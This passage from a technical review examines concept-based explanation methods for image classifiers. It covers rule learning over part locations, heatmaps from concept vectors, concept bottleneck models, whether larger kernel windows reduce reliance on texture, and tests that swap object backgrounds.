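| ResNeXt-50 | nose above mouth, third part above nose | 99.75% |
| VGG16 | nose above mouth, third part above nose | 99.60% |
| AlexNet | third part above nose and mouth, and left of nose | 99.05% |

The rule for AlexNet can reject a face in which the nose and mouth are swapped, even though it does not compare the two. Suppose one eye is 30 pixels to the left of the nose. In a proper face, the nose might be 40 pixels lower than the eye. This is less than twice the horizontal distance, so the eye counts as left of the nose. If the nose is where the mouth should be, it might be 75 pixels lower, which is more than twice the horizontal distance, so the eye no longer counts as left of it.

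The high agreement, or fidelity, is weaker evidence about the networks than it may seem. Each network was right on more than 99% of the images, so any rule that correctly describes a proper face will agree with it almost as often. High agreement shows that the located parts contain enough information to solve the task, but not that the network applies the same rule internally.

The rules show that a concept model doesn't need a large window to recover an arrangement. In VGG16's sixth convolution, a window half as wide and half as high as the image would cover 28 × 28 positions. With 256 channels, it would have 200,704 weights to learn from a few hundred images. The rule needs only three rough locations, and it works even though the nose and mouth models have a set IoU of about 0.3. It also makes the arrangement explicit, so a person can read and check it.

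This rule checks how several parts are arranged, but not the shape of each part. If the eye model responds to the texture of eyelashes, the rule will have the same weakness. For a leg, one could train models for the hip, knee and ankle and require their predicted centres to lie roughly in a line. A pair of jeans on a washing line might still satisfy the rule if the knee model had learned to recognise creased denim.

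A fixed window works only for concepts that vary little in size. To handle faces at different distances, Rabold and colleagues suggest training separate models for near and distant faces and merging their results. They also assume that an image shows exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes, so their procedure would fail in a crowd or when a hand covers the mouth.

### Learning relations without concept labels

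CoReX also learns rules about relations, but without trained concept models. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, treat each channel of a network's last convolutional layer as a possible concept. They work backwards from the network's output to calculate how much each channel contributed to the decision and which pixels it drew on. They keep the channels that contributed most, outline the matching regions in the image, and record the regions' relative positions. Aleph then learns rules from these relations. A rule for teapots, for example, might require a spout to the right of a handle. People add names like "spout" afterwards by looking at example images.

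The rules agreed with the networks on 98.6% to 100% of images across four tasks, including the scrambled faces. Finzel and colleagues also tested whether the networks depended on the channels in the rules, which Rabold's team had not done. They first switched off the channels that contributed little, then the channels in the rules as well. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

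| Task | Channels in the rules | F1, minor channels off | F1, rule channels also off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled faces, test images | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women or men, test images | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots or vases, training images | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue, test images | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The network for scrambled faces clearly depended on the channels in its rules. The networks for teapots and tissue did not depend on theirs, even though the rules matched their decisions almost perfectly, so agreement alone is weak evidence that a network uses the channels in its rules. Even the result for faces would be more convincing with a control, such as switching off 31 other channels that contributed about as much. The test also removes whole features, so it cannot show whether a network uses the relations between them.

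In one study, four bird experts ranked explanations of how a network told similar species apart. They preferred highlighted regions combined with written rules to either one alone. The experts agreed moderately well with one another about sparrows but much less about blackbirds.

This method does not favour shape over texture. A channel can respond to a handle, a patch of glaze or something irrelevant, and the rule will describe its location in the same way. When Finzel and colleagues examined the rules for photographs of women, they found one that relied on an artefact at the border of the image. They could exclude it and use Aleph to learn new rules, but this did not change the network.

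*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) describes γILP, a newer system that removes the need for named parts in a different way. It groups the objects in an image by similarity and learns both the rules and the meaning of their terms by gradient descent. It performed well on Kandinsky patterns, which are pictures of simple coloured shapes, but it has not yet been shown to learn rules from spatial information, such as "the nose is above the mouth".

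## Heatmaps from models that read the whole image

Training a segmentation or detection concept model requires labels that show where the concept is in each image. A whole-image concept model needs only a yes-or-no label per image. Researchers work out afterwards which regions produced the model's answer and display the result as a heatmap, brightest over the regions that mattered most. A whole-image model can read every position of the activation map, so it has access to more information about arrangement than a window provides, but yes-or-no labels do little to make it use that information.

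### From a concept vector to a heatmap

Kim and colleagues derive concept activation vectors from whole-image models. To measure how much a class depends on a concept, they calculate the rate at which the class score *h* rises as the activations **a** move along the concept vector **v**, which is ∇*h*(**a**) · **v**. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of the class's images with a positive rate. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive rate for "striped", the score is 0.9.

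The score counts only signs, so "grass" and "dimples" could have the same score for "golf ball" even if one matters far more, as De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual-TCAV*. The score also doesn't show where in the image the concept is, so a high score for "dimples" could come from something else that the vector has picked up.

If the model is linear, however, its score is already a sum over positions. With **v**ᵢ for the weights at position *i* and *n* positions in the map,

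$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a} + b = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{a}_i + \frac{b}{n}\Big).$$

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) uses the terms of this sum as a heatmap. The heatmap accounts for the model's score exactly, but it is as coarse as the activation map, and each term reflects everything in its position's receptive field.

### Concept Localization Maps

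An earlier paper, *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020), proposed two ways to trace the concept score back to the image.

The gradient version keeps only the activations with the largest weights in the concept vector, roughly the top tenth. It then measures how strongly each image pixel affects them, using 15 copies of the image with random noise added. One variant averages the squared gradients over the copies, and another takes the variance of the gradients. If the selection is by absolute size, as the stated reasoning implies, it also keeps activations that count against the concept, and the map highlights the pixels that affect those too.

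The perturbation version covers part of the image with a black patch 30 pixels wide, runs the network again and records how much the concept score changes. It repeats this as it moves the patch across the image in steps of 10 pixels. The method is slow because an image 224 pixels wide needs about 400 runs. The black patches can also disturb the network in ways unrelated to the concept.

To test both versions, Lucieri and colleagues generated 7,500 images loosely modelled on skin lesions, and another 6,000 for training concept models. Each image has a large shape on a black background, with smaller shapes inside it, such as stars, hexagons and ellipses. Ten kinds of small shape serve as the concepts, and combinations of them determine the class. The small shapes vary in colour, size and rotation, and can overlap.

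They marked the brightest 2% of each map and compared it with the true mask. The perturbation version covered 68% of the concept's area on average, against 38% and 36% for the two gradient variants. The best average IoU was only 0.26, partly because the marked area was fixed at 2% of the image. If a concept covers 0.9% of the image, a marked area that includes all of it has an IoU of 0.9/2, or 0.45. With 68% of the concept covered, the IoU would be about 0.27, close to the reported score.

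Localisation improved from VGG16 to ResNet-50 to SE-ResNeXt-50, but average accuracy at detecting whether a concept was present fell from 85.7% to 81.1% to 72.8%. Lucieri and colleagues write that accuracy was higher on the more complex networks, which contradicts their own table, so either the text or the table may contain an error.

They also tried the method on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The network classified gender with 98.6% accuracy. CelebA has no masks for the concepts, so they judged the maps by eye. The perturbation maps for "lipstick" marked the lips, and those for "bald" marked the forehead and scalp. But the maps for "sideburns" marked beards in general, even though the concept model's accuracy was above 80%. Men with sideburns often have beards, and the labels didn't specify which of the two areas was relevant.

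Neither experiment tests whether models rely on texture. The concepts in the synthetic images differ in outline and their colours vary, so a model can't use texture to tell them apart. The masks are circles drawn around each shape, so tracing the points of a star doesn't improve a map's score.

### What an image-level label rewards

Suppose every training photograph of a car also shows a road. The table shows how much each of four positions contributes to the "car" score in three possible models, and the IoU if we mark every position that contributes.

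| Model relies on | Wheel | Door | Window | Road | Sum | IoU with the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole car | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| The wheel | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.33 |
| The road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.00 |

The training loss depends only on the sum, so it is the same for all three models. A model that can read the whole image may therefore rely on one small patch, as long as that patch reliably appears with the concept. A mask would rule out the second and third models.

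Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a model can detect a concept without being trained on labelled examples of it. They used a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset. For each object, they trained a whole-image model on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected images that the model had wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second model with these as the positive examples. The second model's average accuracy on real test images was 74%, compared with 81% for the first.

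The two models' vectors were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the similarity between the two models follows from the design, because the first model chose the second one's examples. Some of the mistaken images also contain relevant cues. For example, a horse model can easily mistake a cow for a horse, and a model trained to find cows could recognise horses by their legs. The experiment still shows that high accuracy is weak evidence that a vector represents its concept, but not how much of the overlap comes from related objects and how much from their surroundings.

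They also compared image-level labels with masks. The last column below gives the share of the heatmap's positive contributions that fell on the object.

| Labels | Weights | Accuracy | Share on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level | one per channel and position | 0.829 | 0.161 |
| Image-level | one per channel | 0.848 | 0.186 |
| Masks | one per channel and position | 0.633 | 0.231 |
| Masks | one per channel | 0.728 | 0.225 |

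Models trained on masks had more of their heatmap on the object but were worse at predicting whether the image contained it. A uniform heatmap would score the fraction of the image that the object covers, so the last column is more useful for comparing models than for judging a single model.

With image-level labels, removing the separate weights for each position improved both scores. On a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, this cuts the number of weights from 100,352 to 2,048. The larger model can store where things are in the image, but 100 training images are far too few for it to learn which arrangements matter.

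In the visualisations for "car", image-level models responded to wheels and stretches of road, while mask-trained models responded to shiny metal. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that mask-trained models in general favoured features spread evenly over the object, often textures. This makes sense because mask training rewards the model for responding at every position on the car, and paint covers more of those positions than wheels do. Masks may therefore encourage models to rely on texture, whereas image-level labels encourage them to rely on whichever cue best predicts the concept, which may be outside the object.

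This evidence comes from looking at pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how stable the models were by flipping images, making them grey, adding noise or replacing the background. Accuracy for the first model in the table fell to 0.551 on new backgrounds. But they did not remove or replace the texture, and making a photograph grey removes the colour but leaves the surface pattern.

### Class activation maps

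Class activation maps, a familiar kind of heatmap learned from image-level labels, mark the regions behind a classifier's choice of class. They often cover a dog's head but leave out much of its body. The head is enough to identify the dog, so training on class labels does little to make the classifier respond as strongly to the body.

Grad-CAM, the most widely used version, weights each channel by its average effect on the class score *h*:

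$$M_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\, a_{i,k}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{\partial h}{\partial a_{j,k}}.$$

A channel that raises the score for "dog" gets a positive weight, and the map is bright wherever such channels are active. ReLU removes regions that lower the score.

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared such maps with masks of objects in ImageNet photographs. On CLIP, Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 44.5% and the best method tested had 60.2%. If the mean covers both object and background, 44.5% is not far above the score of an empty map, which would be about 33% for an object that fills a third of the image. The score also does not show whether a map covered too little of the object or too much of its surroundings, or which cue the network used.

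### One weight per channel

Visual-TCAV turns a concept activation vector into a heatmap with almost the same formula. De Santis and colleagues average the activations of the concept's example images, average those of other images, and subtract one from the other to get the vector **v**. They then average **v** over positions, which leaves one weight per channel:

$$M_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_k\, a_{i,k}\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j v_{j,k}.$$

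The examples and the other images also set the scale, so that brightness is comparable between photographs.

Averaging over positions discards the spatial information in the vector. De Santis and colleagues average to find which channels respond to a concept wherever it appears. The heatmap scores each position separately with the same weights, so the shuffling argument about segmentation concept models applies here too, and it uses no more information about arrangement than a model that reads one position at a time.

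The Visual-TCAV paper tested its method on networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Each class had its own tag, a letter in a coloured square, and the share of training images with tags varied from 0% to 100% between networks. Each network was then tested on images with the wrong tags, where a collapse in accuracy showed that it had relied on them. Visual-TCAV's estimates of how much each concept mattered mostly matched these results. The network trained only on tagged images recognised zebras by the absence of the other two tags, rather than by their "Z", and the method correctly gave the "Z" almost no importance.

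This tests whether the method finds what a network relies on, which mask overlap cannot show, but it does not separate texture from shape. Each tag had its own colour, so a vector for the "T" tag could follow the square's magenta instead of the letter. In another example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the method attributed more than half of the dalmatian score to the concept "spotted". That is evidence that the classifier relies on a surface pattern, and "spotted" is a concept that should follow texture.

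*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) averages each channel over positions in several layers of a classifier and trains a small network to predict CLIP's vector for the same image from these averages. CLIP also turns text into vectors of this kind, so comparing the predicted vector with the vector for a written concept gives a score for that concept without collecting example images of it. The heatmap uses Grad-CAM's formula with this concept score in place of the class score. Because the small network receives only channel averages, every position in a channel has the same effect on the score, so the map again has one weight per channel.

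To score the maps, Kuroki and Yamasaki calculate the IoU at many brightness thresholds and take the area under the resulting curve. They then compare this area with those for a random map and an ideal one:

$$\frac{\text{area} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}.$$

A random map scores 0 and an ideal one scores 1. The table gives averages for ResNet-50 on Broden. The two comparison methods, CLIP-Dissect and WWW, match concepts to single channels. The first column of scores uses the best of four candidate regions for each concept, and picking the best requires knowing the true mask. The second column uses only the method's first choice.

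| Method | Best of four | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| CE-FAM | 0.361 | 0.239 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.334 | 0.220 |
| WWW | 0.278 | 0.180 |

Combining channels helped most for objects, where CE-FAM scored 0.459 and CLIP-Dissect 0.327 in the best-of-four comparison. CE-FAM did worse for colours, scoring 0.294 against CLIP-Dissect's 0.393. The evaluation measures only overlap. It leaves out Broden's texture concepts because they have no masks, and it has no images in which texture and shape conflict.

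*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) trains on pieces of images instead of whole ones. It uses a language model to list the visible attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model to find them. It keeps the activations inside each segment, again takes the difference between two averages, and then averages over positions. Automatic masks replace the image-level labels, so the vector no longer reflects everything else in the picture.

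Replacing their vectors with ones built as in Visual-TCAV lowered the insertion score on ImageNet from 59.2 to 57.0 and raised the deletion score from 8.3 to 10.6. Insertion reveals an image's pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the class score recovers, so higher is better. Deletion removes them in the same order and measures how quickly the score falls, so lower is better. The segments therefore gave heatmaps that better matched what the classifier used, though a map that marks fur would score well if the classifier relies on fur. Cutting out a segment also removes the contrast with the background that makes an outline visible, so the vectors may not represent shape any better.

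Even an overlap test can be too lenient if the mask is larger than the concept. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) describes heatmaps for concepts such as the blue-grey body of an indigo bunting, made by scoring each position of CLIP's 7 × 7 grid. One of its measures is how often the brightest position falls inside the mask of the whole bird, so a heatmap for a concept like a beak would count as correct even if it was brightest on the tail.

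### Localisation in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts a list of named concepts and then chooses the class from those predictions alone. The concepts are part of the network, so training can change how the network represents them. But if the concept labels apply to whole images, a "yellow bill" neuron can respond to any part of a pelican.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, restrict how far each concept neuron's activity can spread. They first compute the neuron's value at every position instead of averaging the activations beforehand. During training, they then do the following:

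1. They find the position with the highest value, **u**.
2. They multiply the value at each position **r** by exp(−‖**r** − **u**‖²/2σ²), which is 1 at the peak and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. They average the result to get the concept's score, and add a loss term that pulls the original map towards the restricted one.
4. They gradually reduce σ, so that the permitted area shrinks from the whole image to a small spot.

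On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, this barely affected accuracy, which was 76.1% compared with 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet. CUB includes the positions of parts such as the bill and throat, and the average error against these positions fell from 6.892 to 0.959. Twenty people rated the explanations, and average satisfaction rose from 0.153 to 0.317.

The fall in error probably overstates how much location accuracy improved. Wan and colleagues measure error by comparing each map with a copy that keeps only the activity around the true point. Suppose a map on a 7 × 7 grid has the value 1 at the right position and 0.5 everywhere else. If the copy keeps only the right position, the squared differences total 48 × 0.25, or 12. A map with a single 1 at the wrong position and 0 everywhere else has a total of only 1, because its copy is empty. A compact map can therefore have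 a low error even in the wrong place. The restriction also centres on the neuron's own peak, so it limits the size of the region without correcting its location. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the neuron can still settle on a misleading cue, and they did not test for texture.

Kazmierczak and colleagues found a more basic problem in bottleneck models that get their concept scores from CLIP. They compared the scores for photographs of the same class with and without a visible part, such as a bird's tail. On CUB, the average score was 15.58 when the part was visible and 15.61 when it wasn't, but 12.73 for a class that lacks the part. CLIP's score seemed to depend on the kind of bird and hardly at all on whether the part was visible. However, images where the part wasn't visible were more often close-ups, which may have raised their scores.

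Their remedy, CHILI, splits CLIP's score into contributions from each patch and each attention head, one of the units that pass information between patches. It gives more weight to heads whose maps overlap with concept masks on a set of training images. The area under the ROC curve for telling present parts from absent ones (0.5 for guessing) rose from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB and from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet. Most of the problem therefore remained, and because the method requires masks, it loses the main advantage of image-level labels. Choosing heads by mask overlap could also favour heads that respond to texture across the whole part, and this would not show up in these scores.

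### Concept vectors tied to a place

The methods that average over positions discard information that a flattened concept vector can hold. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) reshaped the vector to match the activation map and calculated the length of its weights at each position. When the examples had stripes only on the left, the weights were large on the left and close to zero on the right. When stripes covered the whole image, the weights were even on average, although single training runs could still give larger weights at some positions, with these differences cancelling out across runs.

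They used such vectors to test whether a network's response to a concept depends on the concept's location. In Elements, their synthetic dataset, one class was "striped triangles on the left". The TCAV scores for "striped left" and "triangle left" were high, while those for the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from chance.

A vector of this kind represents a pattern at a fixed position, such as "stripes on the left of the image", rather than an arrangement of parts, such as "a knee between a hip and an ankle". If a leg moves three positions to the right, different weights apply to it, so a flattened whole-image model has to learn the arrangement separately for every place where a leg might appear. A detection concept model applies the same window everywhere, so it can learn the arrangement once and find it anywhere in the image.

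An experiment on the same dataset comes close to testing which cue a vector follows. Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks on versions of Elements that differed in how often red and triangles occurred together. When there was no association, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not similar. They were somewhat similar when only triangles were red, and almost identical when, in addition, all triangles were red. In the version where only triangles were red but some triangles had other colours, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class of striped triangles, although colour did not define that class and the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. The network probably did not use the colour, and the score was high because the vector for "red" also partly encoded "triangle".

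In this case, a label for colour produced a vector that partly followed shape. Elements also varies texture separately from shape, so the same design could be used to test whether a vector for "triangle" also partly follows stripes when the two usually appear together.

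## Does a larger window reduce reliance on texture?

A concept model that can learn how the parts of a leg are arranged may still rely on texture, and the review by Schwalbe gives only a brief reason for expecting otherwise. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A standard segmentation concept model uses only the vector at one position.
2. That vector mostly describes local surface pattern.
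3. A window adds information about how neighbouring vectors are arranged.
4. Training leads the concept model to use this information.
5. Therefore, a detection concept model relies less on texture.

### What a single vector contains

The standard segmentation model uses one vector at a time because its kernel is 1 × 1, so shuffling the positions of the map leaves its scores unchanged. Producing a mask does not require this restriction. UPerNet, a network in the review's tables that labels objects together with many related concepts, produces its masks from windows.

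The claim that a vector mostly describes local pattern is most plausible in early layers. In the dissertation, Schwalbe extends it to shallow networks and the middle layers of networks with skip connections. In late layers, the receptive field is usually wide enough to capture more than local pattern, so the claim depends there on the disputed evidence that ImageNet classifiers favour texture.

Even if that evidence is right, a linear concept model learns its own weight for each channel. If 500 of a layer's 512 channels describe surface pattern and 12 describe outlines, the model can give the 500 a weight of zero. The argument works only if the vector contains almost no usable information about shape, which is much harder to defend for a late layer.

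### What a linear model can do with a window

A window contains at least as much information as its middle position. The best window model fits the training data at least as well as the best one-position model, because setting all the weights outside the middle to zero turns the first into the second. The arrangement of features within the window can also be decisive, as it is for the digits on traffic signs.

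However, a linear model can use only some of this information. It adds up evidence from different places, so it cannot always require two things to occur together, such as the left and right edges of a leg, even when the window contains a value for each.

| Window contents | Left edge | Right edge | Leg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| Strong edge on the left only | 2.0 | 0 | no |
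| Strong edge on the right only | 0 | 2.0 | no |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | no |

No choice of weights and threshold gets all four rows right. The leg's row is a weighted average of the other three, with shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. A linear model's score for the leg, before it applies σ, is therefore the same weighted average of its scores for the other three rows. If those three scores are all below the threshold, the leg's score is too.

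A network can solve this problem because it sets negative values to zero between layers. With *L* and *R* for the two edges, it can compute

$$L - \text{ReLU}(L - R),$$

which is the smaller of the two values. The result is 0.8 for the leg and 0 for everything else. A single position in a later layer may therefore contain a combination that a linear model cannot extract from a window in an earlier one. Real layers have many channels, which gives a linear model more ways around the problem, but having the information in the window does not guarantee that the model can use it.

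### What training rewards

Training pushes a model to use the arrangement when it cannot fit the labels using texture, as with those digits. For legs, however, texture is enough to produce good masks if few training pictures show the same fabric on anything else, and the usual losses do not favour shape. Islam and colleagues trained mask read-outs with windows on a frozen ImageNet network, and the read-outs' scores still fell sharply when the textures changed.

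A window can even make texture easier to recognise, because averaging over several positions measures a surface pattern more reliably. Suppose a "denim" channel averages 1.0 on jeans and 0.6 on other cloth, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on both. If the values follow a bell curve and the threshold is 0.8, a model that reads one position is wrong about 25% of the time. The average of nine independent positions has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a model that uses it is wrong about 2% of the time.

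Neighbouring positions have overlapping receptive fields, so the real gain would be smaller. A larger window also adds information about texture, which a linear model can use by giving all nine positions the same weight. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a larger window reduces reliance on texture.

### The kernel-size experiment

Schwalbe's 2021 study of body parts in MS COCO photographs includes the only direct test of whether larger kernels are "needed to avoid texture bias".

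Because a window has to match the size of the concept, Schwalbe sorted people by their estimated height relative to the image. The "far" category ran from 0.2 to 0.38, "middle" from 0.38 to 0.71, and "close" from 0.71 to 1.33. A value above 1 means the person is too tall to fit in the image. Each body part had more than 10,000 training annotations and 300 test annotations in every category.

Schwalbe trained three versions of the segmentation concept model on AlexNet and VGG16:

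- a 1 × 1 kernel, trained on people of all sizes
- a 1 × 1 kernel, trained on one size category
- a larger kernel scaled to the body part, trained on one size category

The last two models have the same training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the kernel. The larger kernels covered the following areas, as fractions of the average person's height in each category.

| Body part | Kernel height | Kernel width |
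|---|---|---|
| Leg | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Arm | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Foot or hand | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Eye | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The larger kernels brought "some improvements but the best layer rarely changed", and Schwalbe concluded that they were not necessary. The dissertation likewise describes the benefits as not significant and advises that larger networks can do without the larger kernels.

Larger kernels mostly did not help early layers catch up with later ones. They should have helped if one-position models did badly in early layers mainly because their view was too narrow. This suggests that later layers are better because of what the network has computed by then, such as combinations of edges that a linear model cannot form itself.

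The comparison was much weaker in the late layers, where scores were generally best. The dissertation's rule is to choose the smallest kernel that covers the concept when the kernel is scaled up to the image. The table applies this rule to VGG16 for an image 224 pixels wide, assuming the average person is in the middle of each size range. Kernel sizes are in positions, with height first.

| VGG16 layer | Leg, close | Leg, far | Eye, close | Eye, far |
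|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th convolution | 35 × 12 | 10 × 4 | 5 × 5 | 2 × 2 |
| 7th convolution | 18 × 6 | 5 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 1 × 1 |
| 10th convolution | 9 × 3 | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 1 × 1 |
| 13th convolution | 5 × 2 | 2 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 |

In the 13th convolution, the larger kernel for an eye is still a single position, so the two models are identical. For a distant leg, it adds only one position. A lack of improvement in such cases is not evidence against larger windows, because the window grew by at most one position.

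### Overlap and reliance on texture

Schwalbe measured set IoU, which does not show what a model relies on. The small improvement has at least two possible explanations. The one-position vectors may already have encoded the shape of the leg, so a larger window added little. Or texture may have been enough to produce a good mask, and both models relied on it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require images in which texture and shape conflict, or in which one of them is missing, and the experiment had none.

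A large improvement would have been just as ambiguous, because a window that averages the denim channel over nine positions could produce a better mask while relying on texture as much as before.

The same study also provides weak evidence that the models did not rely on the fine weave of fabric. In an image 224 pixels wide, a person in the middle of the "far" range is about 65 pixels tall and has legs about 6 pixels wide, too narrow to show the weave. If the models had relied on it, we would expect distant legs to need a very different vector. But in the best layers, the vectors for different sizes were mostly similar, although those for distant people differed the most. The models could still have relied on coarser patterns or on colour.

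The experiment also kept the mask as the target, so it did not test centre prediction. A mask gives a large window little to do. Consider a window as tall as a leg:

| Middle of the window | Contents of the window | Correct output for a mask | Correct output for a centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip | torso and upper leg | yes | no |
| Knee | whole leg | yes | yes |
| Ankle | lower leg and ground | yes | no |

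A model that predicts masks has to produce a "yes" from three different views with a single set of weights. Only the middle of the window is on the leg in all three, so training may well concentrate the weights there, which would make the model close to a one-position model. When the model predicts centres instead, only the view from the knee is a positive example, so the weights can specialise in it. A window might therefore help a model that predicts centres even if it barely helps one that predicts masks.

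The choice of networks also limits the evidence, since AlexNet and VGG16 are old and Schwalbe left Mask R-CNN out of the comparison of kernels. Windows should have helped VGG16 in particular, because it combines distant parts of an image less than deeper networks do. The small gain in VGG16 is therefore some evidence against the suggestion, but it is weak evidence about transformers, where a single position can already draw on the whole image.

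### What a window costs

The number of weights grows with the area of the window. For a layer with 512 channels, the numbers are:

| Window | Positions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 512 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 4,608 |
| 5 × 2 (close leg, 13th convolution) | 10 | 5,120 |
| 9 × 3 (close leg, 10th convolution) | 27 | 13,824 |

Doubling a window's height and width quadruples the number of weights. This may not matter much with 10,000 annotations per category, but many concept datasets are far smaller. Rabold and colleagues had only 452 images per concept for training and validation. With so few examples, a large window can easily fit accidental features of the training images.

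A window is also a fixed template. Even within the "close" category, the tallest people are almost twice as tall as the shortest. In VGG16's 13th convolution, their legs are 3 to 6 positions high, while the kernel is always 5 high. Pose is as much of a problem as size. If someone sits with a leg stretched out sideways, the leg might fill a block 2 positions high and 5 wide, which shares at most 4 of its 10 positions with an upright template. A one-position model avoids both problems because it can mark a leg of any size or pose one position at a time.

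Training a separate model for each size reduces the problem but adds work. Five body parts in three sizes require 15 models per layer instead of five. This approach also requires knowing each person's size, which Schwalbe could estimate for only about 46% of the annotations in MS COCO.

Researchers also can't compare concepts whose kernels differ in size, because cosine similarity is undefined for vectors of different lengths. With 1 × 1 kernels, Schwalbe could check whether the networks represented related body parts in similar ways. Hands were similar to arms and feet to legs, while eyes differed most from the rest. Larger kernels would have ruled out this check. They would also have ruled out comparing near and distant people, because the same body part needs a different kernel size at each distance.

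Finally, a larger window makes a good score harder to interpret. Schwalbe and colleagues stress in the study of background bias that a concept model needs strict limits, and a large window loosens them. In an early layer that mostly detects edges, a concept model with a 35 × 12 window could learn its own template of a leg's outline. It might then rely less on texture, but the information about what a leg looks like would be in the concept model instead of the network. An engineer would therefore learn little from a good score about whether a pedestrian detector represents legs.

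Later work kept the small kernel and added context afterwards. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, attached 1 × 1 concept models to two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. They checked the finished masks against rules such as "heads and limbs belong to a person". If a pixel belongs to a body part but the detector has found no person nearby, the detector may have missed a pedestrian.

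This check uses the positions of neighbouring pixels and keeps the concept vectors comparable, but it does not make the masks less dependent on texture. If the leg model marks a denim jacket hanging on a chair, the check could raise a false alarm. According to the dissertation, the best leg models had a set IoU of 0.33 on Mask R-CNN and 0.31 on EfficientDet, after tuning the threshold for marking a pixel.

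### Why the review still recommended detection

In the dissertation submitted in April 2022, Schwalbe prefers 1 × 1 kernels wherever they work, while the review from the same year recommends more research on detection. These positions are compatible. The experiment tested whether larger kernels are necessary for good masks in two classifiers. It did not measure reliance on texture, which larger kernels could still reduce.

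Detection has other advantages. The dissertation points out that a mask cannot separate two overlapping instances of a concept, such as the arms of two people standing close together. Ragged mask edges also make it hard to find the exact centre of an object. A model that predicts centres directly avoids this problem, whether or not it relies less on texture.

The review credits detection with using more than one position, which is still in some tension with an earlier result. Schwalbe had varied the size of this window a year before, with little effect on the scores. The review does not mention that result in the paragraph where it makes the suggestion.

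## When extra information is background

A window tall enough to cover a leg also covers some pavement and perhaps the wheel of a parked car. A concept model can use these surroundings to raise its score without learning anything about the shape of a leg. The best evidence on how much surroundings matter comes from experiments that swap the background, though none varied the window size.

### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

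The 2025 study of background bias by Schwalbe and colleagues covers 20 concepts from PASCAL VOC and 50 from a subset of ImageNet in which objects are outlined. Most of the concepts are whole objects, such as bicycles, foxes and street signs. The researchers attached segmentation concept models to an early, a middle and a late layer of seven networks. Five were classifiers (VGG16, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and Swin) and two were object detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR).

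Every concept model read one position at a time. Some were Net2Vec models, and the others used the average of a concept's local vectors.

To change the background, they cut out each object along its mask and pasted it onto one of three things:

- a photograph from Places205, a large collection of scenes
- a mosaic of eight irregular cells, each filled with a piece of a scene
- a picture from an image generator, with prompts such as "jungle", "space" or "abstract patterns"

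A background that already contained the concept would spoil the test, so they dropped every photograph for which an ImageNet classifier ranked the pasted object's class among its top five predictions.

### Which backgrounds lower the scores

In the main test, concept models trained on ordinary photographs had to find objects pasted onto ten types of scene. The table shows how Net2Vec's IoU in the late layers, averaged over the seven networks, differed from its IoU on arbitrary pasted backgrounds. A value of −35 means a 35% fall, for example from 0.40 to 0.26.

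| Concept | Machinery | Road | Forest | Water | Open land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | −35.0 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +11.6 | +18.2 |
| Train | −32.5 | −4.9 | +3.7 | +6.4 | +16.6 |
| Boat | −37.9 | −10.9 | +14.0 | +14.0 | +21.1 |
| Horse | −15.1 | −0.1 | +5.8 | +2.9 | +4.0 |
| Person | −6.9 | −2.3 | +1.3 | −0.2 | −2.3 |
| Cat | −0.3 | +2.1 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −4.2 |

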